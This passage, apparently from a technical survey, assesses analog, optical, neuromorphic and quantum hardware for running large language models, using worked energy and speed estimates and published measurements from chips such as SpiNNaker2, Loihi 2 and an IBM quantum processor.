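The 2026 paper proposes dividing a mixture-of-experts model between analog and digital hardware. According to the paper, earlier analog studies of LLMs used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, far below the usual size of mixture-of-experts models. The 8-billion-parameter models in the simulations described above are larger, but still far smaller than DeepSeek R1, which has 685 billion parameters.

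Measurements on real chips lag well behind the forecasts. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* cites a demonstration of ALBERT on a 14-nanometre analog chip, and a 2023 chip for speech recognition. ALBERT is a transformer that analyses text but doesn't generate it. Its layers all share one set of weights, so its base version has only about 12 million parameters, roughly 700 times fewer than LLaMA-3 8B. No one appears to have published the speed, energy use and accuracy of a complete generative LLM, all measured on the same analog chip, so the large energy savings are still forecasts.

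### An optical processor beside a GPU

Optical processors have come further as products. Q.ANT, a German company, sells cards that plug into ordinary servers, and in November 2026 it showed its NPU Gen 2+ running a language model together with an AMD GPU. The optical chip replaced a computationally demanding part of the attention mechanism with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. The demonstration shows that the combination works on real hardware, but not whether it is better than the GPU alone, because Q.ANT's announcement gave no comparative figures for speed or energy, according to *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* ("An AI model has run on an optical processor") on the Russian technology site iXBT.

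The Fourier transform suits optics because a lens produces it naturally, and it is the same for every text, so nothing needs rewriting when a new token arrives. But the transform combines tokens according to their positions, whereas ordinary attention can link "him" to "driver" because of what the words mean. A model that relies more on Fourier transforms might therefore lose accuracy unless its other layers make up for it. Digital chips also compute Fourier transforms efficiently. For 1,024 numbers, the fast Fourier transform takes about 10,000 basic steps, while a direct matrix multiplication takes about a million. The optical chip has to beat the faster method even when the conversion from digital to optical signals and back is included.

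Q.ANT's published figures don't show whether its optical processor would save much energy in running a language model. *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reports tests at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in which, compared with Q.ANT's own first-generation processor, the second generation multiplied matrices more than 50 times faster and used a sixth of the energy on typical workloads. In June, Q.ANT (2026) ran an image generator and a time-series prediction model on the hardware, and set a target of 30 times the energy efficiency of classical processors for matrix operations in the optical circuit, excluding the rest of the machine. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Remember optical computing?*, the processor keeps weights, inputs and outputs in ordinary electronic memory outside the chip. Reading memory uses most of the energy when an LLM is in decode, so a more efficient multiplier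 leaves most of the energy use unchanged.

Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, says that using optical processors alongside CPUs and GPUs would cut the whole system's energy use by a factor of four to five. iXBT's *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026) ("Q.ANT's photonic processor has begun pilot operation in a provider's cloud") reports that this figure comes from simulation and that, as Förtsch stresses, no one has yet shown it on real hardware. Even if the optical part is 30 times as efficient and the interface uses no energy, the optical part must take over work that accounted for about 78% of the original energy use to reach a factor of four, and 83% to reach five.

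Förtsch proposes changing the networks. He argues that GPUs should keep doing the additions and multiplications, while optical chips compute in a single step complicated nonlinear functions that might take a digital processor thousands of steps. Networks built from such functions could need fewer parameters and therefore fewer reads from memory. This is a version of the hardware-lottery argument, and it would be a better reason than faster matrix multiplication to use light. Developers also have to adapt models designed for GPUs, which more than 30 engineering teams are now trying in a pilot at the cloud provider IONOS. A useful result would be a model that matches the quality of a GPU-only one and uses less total energy, counting the host computer, memory and lasers.

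## Neuromorphic hardware and language models

Analog and optical chips reduce the energy needed for each multiplication. Designers of neuromorphic chips aim to avoid much of the computation by having each part of the chip compute only when something happens. Some researchers also expect these chips to add abilities that LLMs lack, such as learning from experience. There is measured evidence that neuromorphic chips can use less energy, though mostly for small models, and much weaker evidence that they add new abilities.

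### How a spiking unit works

Many neuromorphic chips run spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses at particular times instead of continuous values at every step. The most common unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, describe one version of it as

vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − θsₜ + xₜ₊₁

sₜ = 1 if vₜ ≥ θ, otherwise 0

where v is the charge stored in the unit, x the input that arrives at each step, and θ the threshold. The factor λ is less than one, so some of the charge leaks away at every step. When v reaches θ, the unit sends a spike (s = 1) and loses an amount θ of its charge. With λ = 0.8 and θ = 1, a unit might behave as follows:

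| Step | Input | Charge | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9 | no |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.22 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 1.22 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.48 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.38 | no |

The unit sent one message in five steps, while a conventional unit would have passed on a number at every step. If x stays constant, the charge approaches x/(1 − λ), or 5x, so a constant input below 0.2 never makes the unit fire, because the leak offsets the input before the charge reaches the threshold.

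### When silence saves energy

A spike always has the value 1, so the receiving unit adds the connection's weight without multiplying. If the sending unit doesn't spike, the chip doesn't need to read the weight.

Whether this saves energy depends on how many spikes replace one ordinary number. If the network runs for T steps per input and a fraction a of its units fire at each step, each connection carries a × T spikes on average. Each spike requires one addition, and together these additions replace the single multiplication a conventional network would do. If 2% of units fire over 10 steps, that is 0.2 additions per multiplication. If 40% fire, it is 4, and the spiking network saves energy only if an addition uses less than a quarter of the energy of a multiplication, including the energy to fetch the weight and deliver the spike.

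Energy use also depends on batch size, the number of inputs processed together. In *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip*, Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues (2023) compared an Nvidia A100 GPU with SpiNNaker2, a chip developed in Dresden and Manchester with 152 small processors, on recognising hand gestures. For one recording at a time, the GPU used 0.067 joules and SpiNNaker2 used 0.023. When the GPU processed six recordings together, it used 0.011 joules per recording, while SpiNNaker2 still used 0.023. Accuracy was the same throughout. Because the GPU used about the same total energy for six recordings as for one, it would have matched SpiNNaker2 at a batch of about three. Neuromorphic chips are therefore better suited to a single robot or phone than to a data centre that serves thousands of people at once.

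### Training without a derivative

Developers train ordinary networks by calculating how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This doesn't work with spikes. At almost any charge, a tiny change makes no difference to whether the unit fires, so the derivative is zero and training would leave the weights that feed the unit unchanged. Exactly at the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative.

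Surrogate gradients get round this. The network uses real spikes to compute its output, but when training works backwards through the network, it replaces the derivative of the spike with a made-up one. Nazeer and colleagues use a triangle centred on the threshold:

g(v) = γ max(0, 1 − |v − θ|/ε)

With γ = 1, ε = 0.5 and θ = 1, a unit at v = 0.9 doesn't fire and gets a derivative of 0.8. Suppose it should have fired, its input was 1, and the error would fall by 1 if its output rose by 1. At a learning rate of 0.2, the weight on that input increases by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The same input now raises the charge to 1.06, and the unit fires. A unit at v = 0.3 gets a derivative of zero, so this example doesn't change its weights.

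Surrogate gradients made it practical to train spiking networks directly, but training one as large as an LLM is still difficult. A unit's charge at each time step depends on its charge at the step before, so training has to go back through the steps one by one, which GPUs do inefficiently. Pan and colleagues add that the leak and reset of the charge make training unstable, and that a fixed firing threshold leaves many units silent or overactive.

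They therefore use a simpler unit, with no leak and a threshold that adapts to the input. It converts each value into a whole number of spikes in a single step. A GPU can work with that number directly, and an event-driven chip could later convert it into a series of spikes. The number 5 becomes five spikes, or two in binary code (0000101) if each step has its own place value. The whole number and the spikes carry the same information, so using spikes can save energy but can't give the model new abilities.

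### Tianjic and the self-riding bicycle

In 2019, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing presented a mixed chip, Tianjic, as a step towards general AI. In *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* (*Nature*), Pei, Deng and colleagues argued that a platform for general AI should support both the neural networks used in computer science and the spiking networks used in neuroscience. Each of Tianjic's 156 cores could run either kind.

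One chip controlled a riderless bicycle by running several neural networks at the same time. A conventional network detected a person ahead, a spiking network recognised spoken commands, and others tracked the person and kept the bicycle balanced. Another spiking network combined their results and selected the next action.

The bicycle showed that the two kinds of network can exchange results on one chip, where the interface adds little overhead, but not that the mixture was necessary. Conventional networks can also recognise speech and make simple decisions, so a fair test would have compared the bicycle with one that used only conventional networks on the same power budget. The system was also small, with about 10 million connections (LLaMA-3 8B has 800 times as many weights), and it did only the tasks its designers had provided networks for.

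Others have since built hybrid chips. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) describe one whose processors each have an accelerator for conventional matrix multiplication but can also run spiking networks in software. The whole chip draws less than 250 milliwatts under light load. But the researchers concede that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware still lag behind mainstream AI. Since 2019, most of the progress towards general AI has come from LLMs running on GPUs.

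### Language models on SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2

Nazeer and colleagues also ran what they describe as the first language model on a neuromorphic chip, SpiNNaker2. The model was a three-layer recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward. The version they used had 95% of its weights removed, and its units passed on a value only when the value exceeded a threshold. In the same test, SpiNNaker2 used 0.065 joules and an A100 GPU used 1.19, about 18 times as much, but SpiNNaker2 took 170 milliseconds and the GPU took 20. The model predicted text equally well on both chips, but only about as well as LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced.

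The design doesn't scale easily to an LLM. SpiNNaker2 has about 19 MB of memory next to its processors, so LLaMA-3 8B would need more than 400 chips at one byte per weight. Scholze and colleagues' chip can also use up to 8 GB of external memory, just enough to hold the weights. But it reads that memory at no more than 6.4 GB per second, so each token would take at least 1.25 seconds. The same trade-off between memory speed and capacity makes LPUs hard to use for the largest models.

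Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a more modern model with 370 million parameters. Apart from a scaling factor, each weight in its main layers is −1, 0 or 1, so additions and subtractions replace matrix multiplication. Instead of attention, each layer keeps a running state

hₜ = fₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)nₜ

where n is the new information and f, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state remains. The state never grows, so the model has no KV cache. Loihi 2, Intel's research chip, also keeps weights and state in memory beside its 120 cores. As a result, its speed and energy per token were the same for 500 tokens as for 16,000.

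The table compares results for writing text one token at a time, at a length of 500 tokens. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. The score is an average over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted 370M model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.405 | 39.8% |
| Original 370M model, H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 | 39.6% |
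| 370M transformer, H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 | 41.1% |
| Qwen 500M transformer, Jetson | 13.4 | 0.791 | 51.1% |

Loihi 2 was three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy, but it ran a much weaker model. Random guessing would score about 33% on these tests, so the Qwen model scored 18 points above chance and the adapted model less than 7. The adapted model's score comes from a GPU simulation of Loihi 2's number formats. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Qwen's better training, which is plausible, since a transformer with the same training as the original 370M model scored only 41.1%.

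The comparison with the H100 is less informative because the GPU must have spent nearly all its time on overhead when running the transformer. A 370M model takes up about 0.74 GB at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 can read that in roughly 0.2 milliseconds, but the transformer took 45 milliseconds per token. The H100 did better on long prompts, which provide plenty of work to run in parallel. With 16,000 tokens, it ran the original model at 84,600 tokens per second and 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 6,632 tokens per second and 3.7 millijoules per token on Loihi 2.

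The experiment also shows how much joining chips can slow a model and raise its energy use. From measurements on one chip, which held one of the model's 24 blocks, Abreu and colleagues estimated that the full stack would process 71.3 tokens per second and use 0.059 joules per token. When they ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips, the system processed 41.5 tokens per second and used 0.405 joules per token, about seven times the estimate. They expect better software to bring the results closer to the original estimate. The 24-chip system still leaves out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, and the output layer alone would need seven more chips.

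### SpikingBrain on ordinary GPUs

SpikingBrain is far larger, with versions of 7 and 76 billion parameters, but it ran on conventional processors. Pan and colleagues converted an existing model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They report that 69% of the positions in its spike trains contain no spike, which could save energy on an event-driven chip. In their best-known result, the 7B model starts answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner. That gain comes from replacing standard attention with kinds that need less computation, which a non-spiking model could also use.

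*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter successor converted from Qwen3-4B, using less than 5,000 GPU-hours for the language version. The new model solved 71% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 87% for Qwen3-4B. The first SpikingBrain 7B had solved 40%, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-3B, a conventional model less than half its size. SpikingBrain2.0 was further behind Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, where its best version scored 47% and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 77%.

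The spikes caused little of this loss. Converting the finished network to 8-bit numbers that can unfold into spikes lowered its average score by only 0.7% in relative terms. Most of the loss came with the new attention layers and the limited retraining. The new layers were also not always faster. On GPUs with a 128,000-token prompt, SpikingBrain2.0 took 9.0 milliseconds per new token, compared with 6.3 for Qwen3-4B, and it was faster only with much longer prompts.

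Pan, Zhuang and colleagues designed and simulated a circuit for the model's matrix products to estimate what a spiking chip could save. The circuit needed 71% less area and 47% less power than a conventional 8-bit circuit at the same clock speed. Lower power saves energy only if the job doesn't take correspondingly longer. The spiking circuit feeds in each number over seven steps, 36% of which carry a spike, so it replaces one multiplication with about 2.5 additions. The comparison gives area and power but not the time each circuit takes, so it doesn't show which uses less energy per token.

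### Two tests on one model family

Two versions of a spiking language model called SymbolicLight show how much its speed and energy use depend on the hardware. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a 194-million-parameter spiking model with a GPT-2 model of about the same size on an older Nvidia GPU. The spiking model generated 22.8 tokens per second and used roughly 2.8 joules per token, compared with 91.5 tokens per second and 0.9 joules per token for GPT-2. Inactive units saved little on the GPU because it is built for dense matrix operations, and several large parts of the model didn't use spikes anyway.

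*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports results for a newer model on an FPGA. It generated 643 tokens per second at 0.044 joules each, while an RTX 5090 GPU running the same trained model generated 407 at 0.40 joules. Including the energy for reading the prompt, the FPGA used 7.4 times less. This is probably the best recent measurement in favour of such hardware, but the GPU calculated with 32-bit numbers and the FPGA with integers, and the power sensors were not calibrated against each other. The GPU also ran a model designed for different hardware. If V2 has the same threefold energy penalty on a GPU as V1, the FPGA's advantage over an ordinary transformer of equal quality would shrink to about 2.4 times, and a more energy-efficient number format on the GPU would reduce it further.

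The length of the answer can distort such comparisons just as much. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H200. Lengthening its answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut energy per token from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the energy used to read the prompt was spread over more tokens. A tenfold advantage in joules per token is therefore little evidence that one machine is more efficient than another unless both did the same job.

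*Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines sparse activity with a model that produces a block of tokens together, so one read of the weights serves several tokens even for a single user. This would address the main weakness of decode. Its energy figures are estimates based on counts of operations and memory transfers, so they leave out much of what made the 24-chip Loihi 2 system less efficient than expected.

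### What NorthPole says about the definition

IBM's NorthPole chip, introduced in 2023, is a borderline case of neuromorphic hardware. Its designers took inspiration from the brain and spread the memory among 256 cores, but the chip is digital, runs conventional neural networks and uses no spikes. In 2024, IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards and reported a latency of less than a millisecond per token.

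If a chip is neuromorphic whenever it keeps memory next to computation, NorthPole qualifies, but so does Groq's LPU, which people don't usually call neuromorphic. A narrower definition, which excludes NorthPole, also requires the chip to work only when events arrive. This definition is more useful because it separates two possible sources of efficiency gains, memory placement and event-driven operation. NorthPole's speed comes from where its memory is placed. So does much of Loihi 2's advantage in the language test, in which its cores exchanged 16-bit numbers instead of simple spikes. Nobody has yet shown that spikes themselves make a large, capable language model more efficient to run.

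### Would such a chip help an LLM keep learning?

An LLM can use new information in its prompt, but its weights are fixed, so it loses that information when the conversation ends unless other software stores it. Olin-Ammentorp argues that neuromorphic engineers should concentrate on learning in place and on cheap, dense memory, because the chip industry is already making multiplication more efficient. Intel's first Loihi chip, from 2018, could already adjust its own weights. A typical learning rule strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. The rule uses only information available at that connection, so the chip can apply it efficiently and continuously.

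The harder problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Suppose one weight w serves two tasks, with errors of (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Learning the first task sets w to 1. If the network then trains only on the second, w moves to 3 and the error on the first task rises from 0 to 4. Training on both together would set w to 2, with an error of 1 on each. The network would forget as much on a spiking chip as on a GPU if both used the same learning rule.

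Even supporters of neuromorphic general AI treat this as unsolved. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey linking neuroscience, neuromorphic computing and general AI, list four critical challenges, including lifelong learning without catastrophic forgetting, combining spiking dynamics with large pretrained models, and uniting language with sensing and movement. These are what a neuromorphic part is supposed to contribute to an LLM. The language models on SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2 used fixed weights trained elsewhere, so they did not test learning on the chip.

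Living neurons are the extreme case of hardware that learns in place. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported in *Neuron* that about 800,000 human and mouse brain cells on an electrode array got better at a simplified version of the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells and stimulated them unpredictably when the paddle missed the ball. Neuromorphic hardware usually means devices that model a nervous system, so a dish of real neurons falls outside the term. Engineers can't load an LLM's weights into the dish or copy what it has learned into another one, and the cells eventually die.

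### Senses and movement

Low-power sensing is a more realistic contribution. An event camera, for example, reports only the pixels where brightness changes, so a still scene produces almost no data. Nazeer and colleagues tested SpiNNaker2 on recordings from such a camera, and it recognised 11 gestures with 97% accuracy at about 0.4 watts. But SpiNNaker2 did only the last part of the work, after they had grouped the events into frames and used a conventional network to extract the important features.

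In a household robot, a chip like this could watch for gestures and wake an LLM when someone needed an answer. Watching all day at 0.39 watts would take 9.4 watt-hours. If the LLM answered 20 questions, each needing 10 seconds on a 300-watt GPU, answering would add about 17 watt-hours. An A100 watching all day at the 61 watts it drew in the gesture test would use almost 1,500 watt-hours for that alone. The two technologies complement each other well in this example, though the gain is in energy. A small conventional chip could also do the watching, much as one listens for a wake word in some phones, and the neuromorphic chip would have to beat that chip too.

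No one appears to have published an experiment in which an LLM and a neuromorphic chip share a task and outperform the same LLM paired with a conventional chip on the same budget. The closest work joins LLMs to neuromorphic sensors. *EventGPT* (2025), for example, describes an LLM that answers questions about event-camera recordings, but conventional processors do all the computing. Tianjic's bicycle combined sensing, speech and movement on a neuromorphic chip, but its speech network only recognised commands, and nobody has published a version that replaces that network with an LLM.

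## Quantum processors and language models

Analog, optical and neuromorphic chips can save time or energy on work that a GPU could also do. Quantum processors (QPUs), by contrast, may be able to solve a few problems in hours that would take any conventional machine longer than a lifetime. Running a language model isn't known to be one of those problems. Engineers could still run part of an LLM on a QPU, let the LLM call the QPU as a tool, or use AI and AI hardware to keep the quantum machine working.

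### Amplitudes, interference and measurement

A qubit has two amplitudes, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Amplitudes are complex numbers and can be negative. Their squared magnitudes add up to one. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities equal to these squared magnitudes, and destroys the amplitudes.

A common operation, the Hadamard gate, turns the amplitudes (a, b) into

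((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

The gate changes a qubit from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), so a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gate acts again before anyone measures the qubit, it returns to (1, 0), because the two contributions to the second amplitude, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel. This cancellation is an example of interference. Ordinary probabilities are never negative, so they can't cancel like this.

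Now suppose another operation flips the sign of the second amplitude between the two gates. A measurement right after the flip would still give 0 or 1 with equal probability, but after the second gate the qubit is at (0, 1) and always gives 1. Many quantum algorithms similarly store information in the signs of amplitudes, which can't be measured directly, and then use interference to convert it into a measurable outcome.

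A system of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, and one operation can change all of them. But a measurement returns only n bits, chosen at random with probabilities given by the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes. A quantum computer is therefore useful only if interference first cancels most of the wrong answers, and researchers know how to do this for relatively few kinds of problem.

### Getting data in and answers out

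Twelve qubits have 4,096 amplitudes, one for each number LLaMA-3 8B uses to represent a token. This storage seems very compact, but loading 4,096 arbitrary numbers into the amplitudes takes thousands of operations, so even an algorithm that then needs only a dozen steps saves little.

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) estimate how fast a future quantum computer could read data under generous assumptions. The machine has 10,000 error-corrected qubits, takes 10 microseconds per operation, and can operate on all its qubits at once. It could read at most 1 gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 gigabits per second for a chip like Nvidia's A100. At those rates, reading the 16 GB of weights in LLaMA-3 8B would take the quantum computer about two minutes and the A100-class chip 13 milliseconds. If the quantum computer had to load all the weights for each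 new token, as a GPU does in decode for a single user, loading alone would take about two minutes per token.

Reading out the answer is also slow. Each run gives one outcome, so estimating a probability takes many runs, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. With 8,192 runs, an estimate of a 25% probability is typically off by about half a percentage point, and making it ten times more precise would take a hundred times as many runs.

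Loading data and reading out results can cancel even an exponential speed-up. Hoefler and colleagues point out that the best-known quantum method for solving systems of linear equations loses its exponential speed-up if the machine has to load the matrix from ordinary data or read out the whole solution. They conclude that quantum computers suit big computations on small data. A quantum memory could in principle supply stored data to all the amplitudes at once. However, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, observe that the conventional processors needed to keep such a memory running could often solve the task themselves.

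### Quadratic and exponential speed-ups

To find one marked item among a million, a conventional search needs about 500,000 tries on average, while Grover's quantum algorithm needs about 800 steps. This speed-up is quadratic, meaning that a conventional computer takes on the order of N² steps to do what a quantum computer does in N. In an exponential speed-up, the number of conventional steps grows like 2ⁿ for a problem of size n, while the number of quantum steps grows like some fixed power of n.

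A quantum step takes much longer than a conventional one, so a speed-up pays off only on large enough problems. Suppose each step contains M basic operations, which take 10 microseconds on the quantum computer and 10⁻¹⁴ seconds on a conventional chip that does many in parallel. With a quadratic speed-up, the two machines take equally long when

N × M × 10⁻⁵ = N² × M × 10⁻¹⁴

which gives N = 10⁹. The conventional chip then takes N² = 10¹⁸ steps. Both machines need 10⁴ seconds, or 2.8 hours, for each operation that a step contains, so with 100 operations per step they would break even only after 12 days. The table gives the result for other speed-ups. Its last row assumes that the quantum computer needs N³ steps where the conventional one needs 2ᴺ.

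| Speed-up | Quantum steps at break-even | Time at break-even, per operation in a step |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1,000,000,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Cubic | about 32,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Quartic | 1,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| Exponential | about 100,000 | 1 second |

The difference between a quadratic and an exponential speed-up grows quickly beyond break-even. With a quadratic speed-up, the quantum computer is only ten times faster on a problem that takes ten times as many quantum steps as at break-even. In the exponential example, break-even comes at N = 47, and at N = 80 the quantum computer would need 5 seconds while the conventional chip would need almost 400 years.

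Hoefler and colleagues use more detailed estimates and allow the quantum computer two weeks to break even. With a quadratic speed-up, each step could then contain at most 68 of the simplest logical operations, a fifth of what one 16-bit multiplication needs. They compare the quantum computer with only a single conventional chip. Against a hundred chips running in parallel, it would take a hundred times as long to break even, though a calculation that can't run in parallel would suit it better. They therefore regard quadratic speed-ups as insufficient, including those proposed for many machine-learning methods. Their most promising candidates are problems with little data and an exponential speed-up, above all in chemistry and materials science.

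### Learning from ordinary data

Quantum machine learning uses quantum circuits to find patterns in data. Zhao and colleagues, who are themselves optimistic, list several reasons others doubt its practical value. Many proposed speed-ups apply only to highly contrived problems. Some disappeared when researchers "dequantized" them by finding conventional algorithms that come close to the quantum ones if they can sample the data in a comparable way. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) puts the remaining gap at a fourth power. By the calculation above, a gap of that size could still be valuable, but only if loading the data didn't cancel the gain.

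Quantum models are also difficult to train. Developers usually adjust the settings of a model's gates to reduce an error, much as they adjust the weights of a neural network. In a large circuit with random settings, changing one setting hardly changes the error. If the typical slope is about 2^(−n/2) for n qubits, detecting it takes roughly 2ⁿ runs, or about a billion for 30 qubits and a million billion for 50. Designers can avoid this problem by restricting the circuit, but a sufficiently restricted circuit may be simple enough for a conventional computer to simulate.

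Zhao and colleagues, from Caltech, Google and the start-up Oratomic, have the strongest reply to the objection about loading data. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, never stores the dataset. The machine applies a small rotation for each data point as it arrives, then discards the data point. Suppose there are four possible items, some with a property the algorithm needs to know about, and 400 random samples arrive. Whenever a sample has the property, the machine rotates that item's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. Each item turns up about 100 times, so the amplitudes of those with the property rotate by about 180 degrees in total. This flips their signs, which encodes the dataset in a form that interference can use.

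With this method, Zhao and colleagues prove that a small quantum computer can classify data or solve linear equations with exponentially less memory than any conventional machine would need. The proof relies on quantum mechanics alone and doesn't assume that any problem is hard for conventional computers. In simulations on film reviews and gene-activity data, fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits performed tasks that would require a conventional memory 10,000 to a million times larger.

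The advantage is mainly in memory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional machine with room for the whole dataset would have a comparable running time and might be faster in practice. In these examples, it would need to hold only 60 million numbers (a million times 60), or about 240 MB at four bytes each, which any phone can store. The advantage would become practical for data streams too large for anyone to store. The classifier for film reviews is also a linear rule, much simpler than anything an LLM does.

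Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, examined what running the method requires. The qubits must keep their state while the whole data stream passes through, and the machine must accept new data during a run, but users of current quantum computers generally submit finished circuits. On the IBM processor described below, qubits keep their signs for about 180 microseconds, long enough for fewer than 200 samples at one per microsecond. Markidis instead compiled the samples into a circuit in advance and tested this version on matching DNA sequences. It needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too deep for current machines, and preparing them in advance loses the guaranteed memory saving.

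### A quantum adapter inside Llama

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing has added a quantum component to Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used LLM. Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* that the component lowered the model's perplexity by 1.4% with about 6,000 extra parameters, and that they ran it on a 156-qubit IBM processor.

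An adapter is a small trainable part that developers add to a model while its own weights stay fixed. This one sits in the seventh attention layer, just before the matrix that computes the values. It divides a token's 4,096 numbers into 1,024 groups of four and rotates each group in four dimensions. The rotation comes from the Cayley transform

Q = (I − K/2)(I + K/2)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and K is a matrix whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal. A 4 × 4 matrix of this kind has six independent entries, so the adapter has 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 parameters. In two dimensions K would have a single entry k, and Q would rotate by an angle of 2 arctan(k/2), so k = 2 would give a quarter turn.

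Aizpurua and colleagues trained the adapter on conventional computers. On the quantum processor, each group of four numbers then goes through these steps:

1. Software scales the numbers so that their squares add up to one and loads them as the four amplitudes of two qubits.
2. The processor applies Q and measures both qubits. It repeats this 8,192 times.
3. Software takes the square root of each outcome's frequency, undoes the scaling, and gives each result the sign of the corresponding input.

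The last step uses the input's signs to replace those lost in measurement. If the rotation produced (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each outcome would appear a quarter of the time, and the measurements wouldn't show that the second value was negative. The input's signs are sometimes wrong for the output, so the adapter doesn't compute a true rotation, but the training accounts for this distortion.

Perplexity fell from 8.877 to 8.752. Both figures come from conventional computers, because evaluating the whole test on the quantum processor would have cost too much. When Aizpurua and colleagues added simulated noise like the IBM processor's, perplexity rose slightly to 8.759. The same adapter runs on a conventional computer without the noise, so a classical adapter of equal size does as well.

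The calculation also runs much faster on a conventional computer. The quantum processor took 3 minutes and 6 seconds to process one token's 1,024 groups, and 4 hours and 24 minutes for a full sequence. The same rotations need 16,384 multiplications per token, which a laptop can do in well under a millisecond. Aizpurua and colleagues state that conventional computers can simulate the circuits and that the run demonstrates feasibility, not a computational advantage. They compare it with the first quantum factoring of 15, which mattered because it showed that quantum factoring could be done.

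Block rotations might still be a good design for an adapter, whatever hardware runs them. Aizpurua and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, which they first compressed so that the adapters had damage to repair. They report that rotations perform comparably to unrestricted matrices of the same block size while using about half the parameters. The table instead compares adapters with similar numbers of parameters, using noise-free results. The compressed model without an adapter had a perplexity of 35.31 (lower is better).

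| Quantum-compatible rotations: parameters | Perplexity | Unrestricted matrices: parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 442,000 | 34.38 | 505,000 | 34.23 |
| 1.96 million | 33.50 | 2.02 million | 33.25 |
| 3.98 million | 32.88 | 4.04 million | 32.47 |
| 20.8 million | 31.25 | 17.5 million | 30.15 |

The unrestricted matrices did better each time, and in the last row they did so with fewer parameters. There is no equal-size comparison for Llama, where an unrestricted matrix reached 8.585 but had 16.8 million parameters.

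Aizpurua and colleagues also found two exam questions that the adapted Llama answered correctly and the original didn't. On one, about the rings of the outer planets, the adapted model was right in 90% of repeated attempts at a low-randomness setting, compared with 25% for the original. But the models' scores on MMLU, the test the questions came from, differed by only 0.2 percentage points, so the adapted model must have lost nearly as many correct answers as it gained. Putting adapters in 192 places lowered perplexity by 5.5% but made the model worse at reasoning tests.

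Noise is the obstacle to larger rotations, which would need more qubits. In simulations of SmolLM2 with the IBM processor's error rates, perplexity rose to 1,189 with three-qubit blocks and to 2.3 million with four-qubit blocks. Better hardware could fix this. Aizpurua and colleagues argue that quantum circuits would then describe large rotations very compactly. A 200-layer circuit on ten qubits has about 2,000 settings, compared with about 524,000 for an arbitrary rotation of the same size.

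A conventional computer can also store those 2,000 settings and easily apply the circuit to ten qubits' 1,024 amplitudes. The 4,096 numbers that represent a token in Llama would fit into 12 qubits, which are still easy to simulate. Simulation becomes impractical at around 50 qubits, but filling their amplitudes would take a million billion numbers. A quantum part inside an LLM would therefore need another way of encoding its inputs before it could compute anything a GPU couldn't.

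### A quantum computer as a chemistry tool

Using a quantum computer as a separate tool, outside the language model, avoids most of these problems. For example, to work out how strongly a catalyst binds a molecule, a chemist needs the energies of the electrons, which follow the laws of quantum mechanics. The number of amplitudes in an exact description grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so conventional programs approximate. The state of a group of qubits also has exponentially many amplitudes, so it can represent the electrons directly. The input is short, just the types and positions of the atoms, and the output may be a single energy.

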